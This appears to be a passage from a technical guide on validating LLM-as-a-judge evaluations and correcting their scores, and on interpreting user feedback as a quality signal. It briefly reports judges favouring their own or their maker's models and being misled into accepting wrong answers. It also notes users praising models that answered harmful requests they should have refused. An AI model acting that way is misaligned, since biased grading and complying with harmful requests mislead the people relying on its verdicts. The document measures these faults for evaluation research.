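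High repeatability was a poor guide to quality, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192. The study measures this bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the first answer when each pair appears in both orders, so an unbiased judge scores 0 and the maximum is 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high repeatability, at 0.988, and a position bias of 0.125.

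From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Run each comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judgements at least three times with randomness turned down to zero and stored responses switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
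5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is useful for rejecting bad judges, but passing it is not enough. It doesn't require testing on any of the team's own requests or measuring how well people agree. DeepSeek V3.2, with a position bias of 0.094, would pass the last step. The study also switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where possible, so models that reason at length before a verdict may behave differently.

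### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is the easiest to detect, because a team only has to swap the answers and count how many verdicts change. Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by comparing two answers from the same model to the same question. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. When verdicts were inconsistent, the judge usually preferred whichever answer came first. Newer judges did better in the study by Norman and colleagues, where swapping changed about 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

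The cautious remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins twice, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties. Assigning the order at random takes half as many judgments and works for averages over many comparisons, but it leaves individual verdicts biased. Judges may also call too few ties on their own. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a GPT-4.1 judge called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn requests, including those where both answers were poor, which led it to contradict people's preferences more often.

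Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. To detect it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they suggest that length bias has become a much smaller problem.

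That conclusion may be too optimistic, because ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, and a correlation can't separate their effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for a very small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. One of those models, M2.7, had a correlation of 0.0004 in the study by Norman and colleagues. A padding test on the team's own responses is therefore worth the small effort.

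A length-controlled win rate tries to remove this bias from comparisons between models. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit a formula to the judge's choices. Without its term for the difficulty of each request, it is roughly

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(a + b × L),

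where L is the difference in length on a standard scale, a is the model's advantage when the answers are equally long, and b is the effect of length on the judge. Setting L to 0 gives the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.6 and the model's answers are all one unit longer. Its ordinary win rate is sigmoid(0.8), or 69%, and its length-controlled win rate is sigmoid(0.2), or 55%. The formula can't tell padding from useful detail, so it also takes credit away from a model whose answers are longer because they contain something the user needed.

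Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It is harder to measure, because the judge's own answer may really be better. One solution is to compare the judge's choices with people's on the same pairs of answers. Arena (2026), which runs a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, found that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those same responses.

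Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, made a similar comparison with 4,000 of the site's votes from 2025. They counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and calculated how much higher each judge scored a provider's models than voters did. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this gap was 0.17 larger for Anthropic's models than for other providers'. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 0.19 larger for Google's models. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 0.14 smaller for Anthropic's models, so a team can't predict the bias from the judge's maker alone.

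Judges can also be misled by the answers they are grading. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, including some on problems it could solve when asked separately. When Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem first and gave it that solution as a reference, it failed in only 3. The same precaution would probably help a judge grading the tutoring assistant's replies about the reversed proof.

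### Grading scales and the wording of prompts

The choice of grading scale affects how closely a judge's grades match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the grades are identical. Agreement between the average human grade and the average model grade was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the higher agreement on the 0–5 scale was not simply due to fewer possible grades.

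A scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable default, but the evidence for it is limited. The test used only 25 items from each of six benchmarks, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. Tasks with clearer answers raised the overall average far above both figures, so the kind of task matters more than the scale. Small differences between grades may be meaningless on any scale. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) found that a one-point gap on a judge's 10-point scale did not reflect a real difference between answers, but gaps of two points or more nearly always matched people's choices.

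Item response theory can help to explain why a judge's grades are unreliable. It comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, assume that each response has an underlying quality θ and that the judge gives it a grade of at least k with probability

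P(grade ≥ k) = sigmoid(α(θ − β_k)).

Here β_k is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a grade of at least k as a lower one, so a strict judge has high values of β. A larger α means the judge separates good responses from bad ones more sharply. Suppose two judges both have an α of 2 and grade a response of quality 1. A lenient judge with a β_4 of 0 gives it at least a 4 with probability 0.88. A stricter judge with a β_4 of 1 does so with probability 0.5. Their grades will often differ, although they are equally good at telling responses apart.

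Choi and colleagues gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then calculated two figures. The first shows how much the judge's measurements vary between versions of the prompt, and they accept values up to 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance),

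and they accept values of at least 0.70. No judge passed on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o passed with 0.06 and 0.90. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a similar reliability of 0.89 but varied by 0.60 between prompts, so its main problem was sensitivity to wording.

A remedy that makes one judge more consistent can make another less so. With detailed instructions and a request to reason first, GPT-4o's variation when judging the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.11 to 0.47. The model also infers θ from the judge's own grades, so a judge that consistently rewarded medical jargon could pass both tests. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the estimates with people's in a separate second stage.

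### Agreement on responses and agreement on models

A judge can be wrong about many individual responses and still identify the better model. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, and the judge matches their choice 65% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. The judge will choose A in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. A's lead is smaller, but it can still be detected with enough comparisons. If the judge also favours B by more than three points, it will pick the wrong model, and more comparisons will only make that result look more certain.

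*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports encouraging agreement between its judge and people. On individual answers, their weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences in grades more heavily, was 0.635. The rank correlation between their orderings of the models was 0.88. Han and Kim got more varied results when they compared five judges with voters on single choices, on the ranking of nine models, and on 23 pairs of models with a clear winner in the votes.

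| Judge | Kappa on single choices | Kendall correlation of rankings | Pairs with the same clear winner (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 |

All the kappas are low, partly because each comparison had only one vote, which reflected one user's tastes. Flash-Lite and Haiku still ranked the models almost as voters did, and 25 verdicts were enough to find the voters' winner in 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna's errors did not cancel out, because it strongly favoured Anthropic's models, which voters had put in the last three places. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed. The larger Claude models matched voters less well than Haiku did, but this doesn't make them worse judges of correctness,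 since voters may reward presentation.

A second automatic judge is not a good substitute for human labels. Flash-Lite and Haiku come from different companies, but each got one pair wrong, and it was the same pair. Han and Kim also report from Arena's analysis that when 12 judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

To choose between two models or two prompts, a team needs a judge that agrees with people about which is better overall. It should test the judge on systems that are about as close in quality as the ones it wants to compare. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the judges that do best on individual responses are often not the best at ranking systems, so a leaderboard that scores judges on individual responses is a poor way to pick one for comparing systems.

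If the team wants to block bad answers, choose the best of several candidates or label training data, it needs a judge that agrees with people on individual responses, because each wrong verdict affects a user or teaches the model something false. A judge with a specificity of 0.4 is unsuitable for blocking bad answers even if it ranks models perfectly. To report what share of answers are good, the team also needs the judge's error rates so that it can correct that share statistically. For a personalised assistant, the human labels have to come from the person it serves.

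## Correcting a judge's errors before reporting a result

Suppose a judge approves 60% of an assistant's answers, but approves some bad answers and rejects some good ones. The true share of good answers is 60% only if these two kinds of mistake are equally common. If people have labelled some of the answers, a team can estimate how often the judge makes each mistake and correct the score.

### Why the raw score is biased

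Let θ be the share of answers that people would approve, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge approves a share q₁ of the good answers, which make up θ of the total. It also wrongly approves a share 1 − q₀ of the bad answers, which make up 1 − θ. On average, it therefore approves

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The share of answers this judge approves is p = 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the share that are actually good. The judge would approve 30% of answers even if all were bad, and only 90% if all were good. Its raw score is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above 0.75.

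Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, first published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. If the raw score rises from 0.60 to 0.66 when the team changes its assistant, the corrected score rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The raw scores are too high, but the difference between them is smaller than the real improvement because the judge's errors multiply every difference by J.

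The method extends to grades if the team replaces the two rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers of each true grade. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 papers on a six-step scale, the judge graded about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. If a rare grade has too few labels, the team has to merge it with another grade.

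### How many labels the correction needs

A team never knows q₁ and q₀ exactly. It estimates them from a calibration set, so their uncertainty has to go into the confidence interval. With n answers that only the judge has seen, m₁ labelled good answers and m₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Suppose n is 1,000, people have labelled 100 answers as good and 100 as bad, and the raw score is 0.60. The three terms are 0.00024, 0.00053 and 0.00023. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.052, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 0.57 to 0.63 and miss the corrected value of 0.50. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 labels, and more judge verdicts can't reduce that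 part.

Lee and colleagues also adjust this formula slightly for small samples. In 10,000 simulated evaluations of this size, their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few values of θ.

They estimate that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. But their example has a raw score of 0.30, which for this judge means that no answers are good, and the interval can't extend below zero. When half the answers are good, the formula above gives about 640 labels for the same width, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

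A team can get more from its labels by dividing them unevenly between good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of 10 of each to get rough error rates, and then aim for

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

If 20% of answers are good, this judge's raw score is 0.42 and the formula divides 200 labels into 141 bad answers and 59 good ones. With unlimited verdicts, the margin of error falls from 0.12 to 0.10. But nobody knows which answers are bad until people have labelled them, so the team needs an existing supply of labelled answers. It shouldn't use the judge's verdicts to find them, because that would distort the error rates it is trying to measure.

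### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, estimates how far the judge is off on average, without separating the two kinds of mistake. People label a random sample of the answers. Let y be the share they approve, p_lab the share the judge approves in the same sample, and p the share it approves among the remaining answers. The PPI estimate is

θ = p + (y − p_lab).

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts:

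θ = y + λ(p − p_lab).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. When unlabelled answers far outnumber labelled ones, that value is approximately θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)), so a judge with a J of zero gets no weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1/J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, so one formula covers all of these methods.

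For example, suppose people approve 60 of 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge approves 54 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40, or 66 in total. It then approves only 60% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than average by luck. The estimate of how many answers people would approve should therefore be below 60%. The methods differ in how far they lower it.

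| Method | λ | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.039 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.54 | 0.042 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.062 |

The order of the last three methods holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI++ has the smallest variance of the three and Rogan-Gladen the largest, unless the judge is perfect. In this example, Rogan-Gladen is also less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge.

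Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain from PPI++ as an effective number of human labels:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)),

where N_lab is the number of labelled answers, N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here ρ² is about 0.385, so the 100 labels are worth about 160. A test on real data in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found a similar gain, with 100 labelled conversations worth between 143 and 157.

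Most of the gain in precision comes from a fairly small number of judge verdicts. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant, using 30 queries labelled by humans and 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding the judged queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as having 48 human-labelled queries instead of 30. The judging cost $946, but 3,000 judged queries would have given nearly the same precision for about a twentieth of the price.

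### Which correction to use

PPI++ is usually the better choice if people can label a random sample of the answers the team wants to score. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled answers contain a different mix of good and bad from the answers being scored, for example because the team added bad ones to test its judge.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Half the answers in the labelled set are good, but 80% of the answers users receive are. The judge approves 60% of the labelled set, so PPI subtracts 10 points from its scores. It approves 78% of the users' answers, so PPI gives 68%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.78 − 0.30)/0.6 = 80%. PPI is wrong here because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, whereas Rogan-Gladen assumes only that its sensitivity and specificity are the same. Lee and colleagues found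 the same pattern in simulations.

Even that assumption can fail, for example if the judge is more lenient with long answers and the new answers are longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers and then combining the results.

Rogan-Gladen becomes very imprecise with a weak judge because it divides by J. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, its intervals were roughly 10 times as wide as those from PPI++. Ordinary PPI can also reduce precision, because it gives the judge full weight. On ratings of work tasks in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), full-weight correction with weakly correlated judges produced standard deviations up to 1.8 times those from human labels alone. Tuning the weight brought the ratio to between 0.96 and 1.02, so the judge barely changed the precision.

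### Reusing one model's labels for another

A team might measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every new model, because they seem to describe the judge. This saves labels and makes comparisons look more precise. When two models share the same rates, the difference between their Rogan-Gladen scores is (p_B − p_A)/J. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers and 200 labels, each version's score had a margin of about 0.10. With shared rates and 1,000 answers from each version, the interval for the improvement from 0.50 to 0.60 would run from about 0.03 to 0.17.

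In May 2026, Fiedler warned that this shortcut can make the worse model look better, with an interval that excludes the truth. The judge may make different mistakes on different models' answers. If model A borrows rates measured on model B, then with plenty of data A's score is off by

(θ_A × Δq₁ − (1 − θ_A) × Δq₀) / J_B,

where Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. When J is small, even a modest mismatch causes a large error.

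Fiedler first simulated two models whose true scores differed by 0.05. In one set of simulations, the judge's J was 0.05 higher for the better model, and the judge's overall quality varied. Intervals from shared Rogan-Gladen contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. In another set, J was 0.3 for the worse model, and the gap in J grew from 0 to 0.3. At the largest gap, shared Rogan-Gladen was further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++, using labels from each model, stayed close to its intended 95% coverage in both sets.

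The real case used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer removed and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct choice. A third of the 717 questions served as the calibration set. On the test questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points for Gemma 3. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a team might when comparing a new model with one it has already tested.

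| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.382 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3's lead, raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Gemma 3's lead, shared Rogan-Gladen | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Gemma 3's lead, PPI++ with each model's labels | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error worse. Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was right more than three quarters of the time, but its raw score was 0.699, and correcting it with Qwen's rates lowered it to (0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/0.383, or about 0.25.

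Measuring Rogan-Gladen's rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use, such as −0.635 to 0.528. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overstated the lead about threefold. Doubling its labels hardly changed the estimates. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set may partly explain these results.

Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A low J makes any correction unreliable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, the team shouldn't share calibration between the models. Checking this requires labels for both models, which reduces the saving from sharing.

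Sharing a correction between two models can be unsafe even when the interval for their difference in J includes zero. On maths questions, that interval included zero for both judges, and the models were almost equal, with a true difference of 0.003. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089 and 0.057, with intervals that excluded zero.

The difference in J can also be small when sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.159 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, but its sensitivity was 0.055 higher. These differences partly cancel in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but they add up in the bias formula. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 0.208 when the true lead was 0.012. A team should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

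The same problem arises when a judge compares groups of texts written by people. Arawjo had six judges score 860 student essays on four topics. Their average agreed well with trained raters, with a kappa of 0.66. But a standard test found a significant difference between topics in the judges' scores (p = 0.00019) and not in the raters' scores (p = 0.47). The judges had been too generous on one topic and slightly too harsh on another. After a PPI correction with 30 labelled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

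### What to state in a report

Fiedler and Arawjo each provide a checklist. Combining them gives a template for reporting a judge-based score:

- **Result:** what the score estimates, the corrected value with its interval, and the raw value.
- **Judge:** the exact model version, prompt and settings.
- **Labels:** how many there are, which model's answers they cover, how the team sampled them, who labelled them and how well those people agreed.
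- **Correction:** the method, the effective number of labels, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.
- **Judge quality:** sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals.
- **Comparisons:** whether the models answered the same requests, whether they share calibration, and the differences in sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.

For the example with 100 labels, the main part of the report could read:

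> People would approve an estimated 56% of this version's answers (95% interval 49% to 64%). The raw judge score was 60%. The estimate uses PPI++ to combine 100 randomly chosen answers that people labelled with 10,000 that the judge scored, and is about as precise as an estimate from 160 human labels alone. The judge's sensitivity was 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95), its specificity was 0.70 (0.55 to 0.82) and its Youden's J was 0.60 (0.44 to 0.76).

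If J is low or differs clearly between models, the report should make a weaker claim. Switching to whichever method gives the most favourable number would defeat the purpose of the correction.

### When human labels alone are the better buy

A judge must be quite accurate to be worth using with Rogan-Gladen. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition derived by Lee and colleagues requires both to be above about 0.85, even with unlimited free verdicts. If both are 0.9, the judge helps only when the true score is between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

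PPI++ is more forgiving, but it may still save few labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge below 0.2. With 30 labels, 300 judged answers and a ρ² of 0.4, using the judge improves precision only as much as adding about 17 labels would. Building and checking the judge could easily take longer than labelling 17 more answers. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each model or prompt and sets 15 as the minimum for any correction.

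Judges are least useful for testing the strongest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, no unbiased correction can more than double the effective number of human labels. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Chen and colleagues' test on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models shows how little a weak judge can add. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set contained about 41 to 49 votes. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given narrower intervals than either judge did, at about 0.23 to 0.26.

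## Using real users' reactions as a score

Users know what they wanted from a request, while people who label responses for a test usually have to guess. A deployed product can easily record users' reactions. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction in what the user does or writes next. Both are hard to interpret because most users never rate anything and people react for many reasons besides the quality of an answer.

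### The signals a product can collect

Users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found in *Reading Between the Lines* that developers using an assistant at Google gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Implicit signals are more common but more ambiguous.

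| Signal | Who gives it | How often | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | The few users who bother to click | Under 1% of responses at Google and Meta | Strong feelings, a friendly tone, the end of a chat |
| Side-by-side choice | Users shown two answers | Only when the product offers a choice | Length, style, which answer came first |
| Edit | Users who keep working on the text | Only where the product can see the final version | A change of mind, or personal touches to a good draft |
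| Retry | Users who ask again | Varies by product | Curiosity about another version, a technical fault |
| Follow-up message | Anyone who continues the conversation | About two thirds of conversations at Google | A new task, politeness, a bad mood |
| Return visit | Every user, by returning or staying away | Known only after days or weeks | Habit, need, lack of an alternative |
| A/B test result | Randomly chosen groups using different versions | Whenever the team runs a test | Novelty, or a version that attracts more clicks |

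Conversation length is especially ambiguous. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BoRP* that a long session can mean the user is absorbed or confused. In the Google study, conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones, so treating long conversations as successes would have rewarded failures.

Products could also record physical reactions. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to see where they looked while reading responses. This information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, but many users would probably refuse to share such data.

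### Who clicks

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users are satisfied with its answers, and 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 1,000 users, 16 of the 800 satisfied ones click thumbs-up and 20 of the 200 dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. Only 16 of the 36 ratings, or 44%, are positive, even though 80% of users are satisfied.

In general, if a share s of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click at rates a and b, then

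positive share of clicks = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

This is selection bias, because the people who answer differ from the people who don't in how satisfied they are, which is what the team wants to measure. A million users would give the same 44%, only more precisely. The team can't detect the bias from the clicks either, because it would also expect 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down per 1,000 users if only 44% of users were satisfied and every user had a 3.6% chance of clicking.

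To correct the figure, the team needs outside information about the click rates. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this on about 10,000 responses, 62% of which GPT-4 had graded as good. The simulated users were up to ten times as likely to click when dissatisfied as when satisfied. The raw average of the clicks was 26%. Statistical models without outside information about the click rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model that started with rough assumptions about those rates estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

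That test was favourable because the model's assumption that about 7% of satisfied users would click matched the middle of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulation drew the rate. A real team could easily guess the rate wrong. It would be safer to ask a random sample of users whether the answer helped, and try hard to get replies from most of them, or to have people label a random sample of conversations.

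### Estimating satisfaction from conversations

A satisfaction estimator predicts from a conversation how the user felt about it, so it can also score conversations with users who never click a feedback button. Building one requires deciding what counts as evidence. The signs of satisfaction in *WildFeedback* (2024) include thanking the assistant, learning something and following its advice. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses four labels from earlier work for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and corrects it, or asks for something missing. These signs are all uncertain, since people sometimes follow bad advice or say thanks for work that failed.

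Next, the team labels some conversations and trains a classifier on them, or gives the label definitions to a language model. Either method needs the message the user sent after the response. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), adding that message raised a classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied turns) from about 75% to 95%. The gain was much smaller on data from a deployed system, where users didn't have to explain what was wrong with a bad response.

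Accuracy alone can make an estimator look better than it is, as it can with a judge. In the *WildFeedback* test, GPT-4 was 91.7% accurate at spotting satisfaction, but its sensitivity was only about 73%, and so was its precision (the share of the messages it marked as satisfied that really were). These figures imply that only about 15% of messages expressed satisfaction, so a program that marked none as satisfied would have been right about 85% of the time.

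An estimator should also be able to abstain. Sun and colleagues, at Alibaba, had experts grade 700 sessions from 1 to 5 and trained a small regression to predict the grades from a language model's internal activity. They trained a second regression on an earlier layer of the same model. Errors tend to be larger when the two predictions differ widely, so the system can send those sessions to a person or a more expensive judge. The estimator's agreement with the experts was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3-Max, a large model prompted to act as a judge.

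A score that agrees with experts may still disagree with users. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) used ratings from the people who had held the conversations. A language model that read the transcripts identified the more satisfying of two conversations 70% of the time. A model that saw only the timing of messages and how far they moved from one topic to another reached 68%. Combining the two reached 80%, which suggests that the transcript alone leaves out a good deal of what users felt.

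*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out that a score for a whole conversation can't show which reply pleased or annoyed the user.

### Sentiment in developers' prompts

Nam and colleagues built a simple estimator for a coding assistant inside Google. They sampled 372 developers who had used the assistant more than ten times between March and May 2025, and treated every message after the first as a possible reaction to the assistant's last reply. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each of these messages on a five-level scale from extremely negative to extremely positive.

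Developers often paste error messages into their prompts, and Gemini tended to classify these as complaints. So when Gemini graded a message as negative, the researchers used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, and had Gemini grade those words alone.

Of roughly 36,000 messages, 83% followed a reply and could be graded. About 7% of all messages were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The method found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs ratings did.

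To check the grades, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category in context. Their written instructions had three labels: satisfied, unsatisfied and "cannot judge". "Cannot judge" was for messages such as a new task without comment, or any they couldn't settle in about three minutes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72. After they resolved their disagreements, Gemini's grades matched their labels for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

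The 75% figure for neutral messages has a large effect on coverage. If the researchers sampled by Gemini's grades, as seems likely, a quarter of the messages it called neutral were really reactions. Those would make up about 19% of all messages, more than twice the 8% in which Gemini found a reaction. It may have missed some because the researchers counted a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction, even when the developer's words had no particular tone. The estimator is therefore good for finding failures worth reading, but it doesn't reliably measure what share of users are satisfied.

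Human readers don't always agree so well. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT conversations, gives a kappa of 0.13 for annotators who judged the quality of interactions. Nam and colleagues' sample contained many messages with a clear tone, which probably made agreement easier.

Developers whose messages were more positive in tone during one four-week period were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next (correlation 0.15). Many presumably returned because they needed the tool.

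### Whether complaints can improve a model

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS comes from Arena's voting site. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In WildChat, they found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback was negative.

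These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that chose them because they contained feedback, and the WildChat sample was small. Some of the praise also came from users congratulating the model for answering harmful requests that it should have refused.

The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They took 20,000 replies that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write better ones, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies. The figures below are for WildChat data.

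| Model and benchmark | Rewritten from the request alone | Rewritten with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, whose questions average about 92 tokens (words or pieces of words), but worsened them on WildBench, whose questions average about 500. With LMSYS data, using the complaints improved only Vicuna's results on MT-Bench and again worsened both models' results on WildBench.

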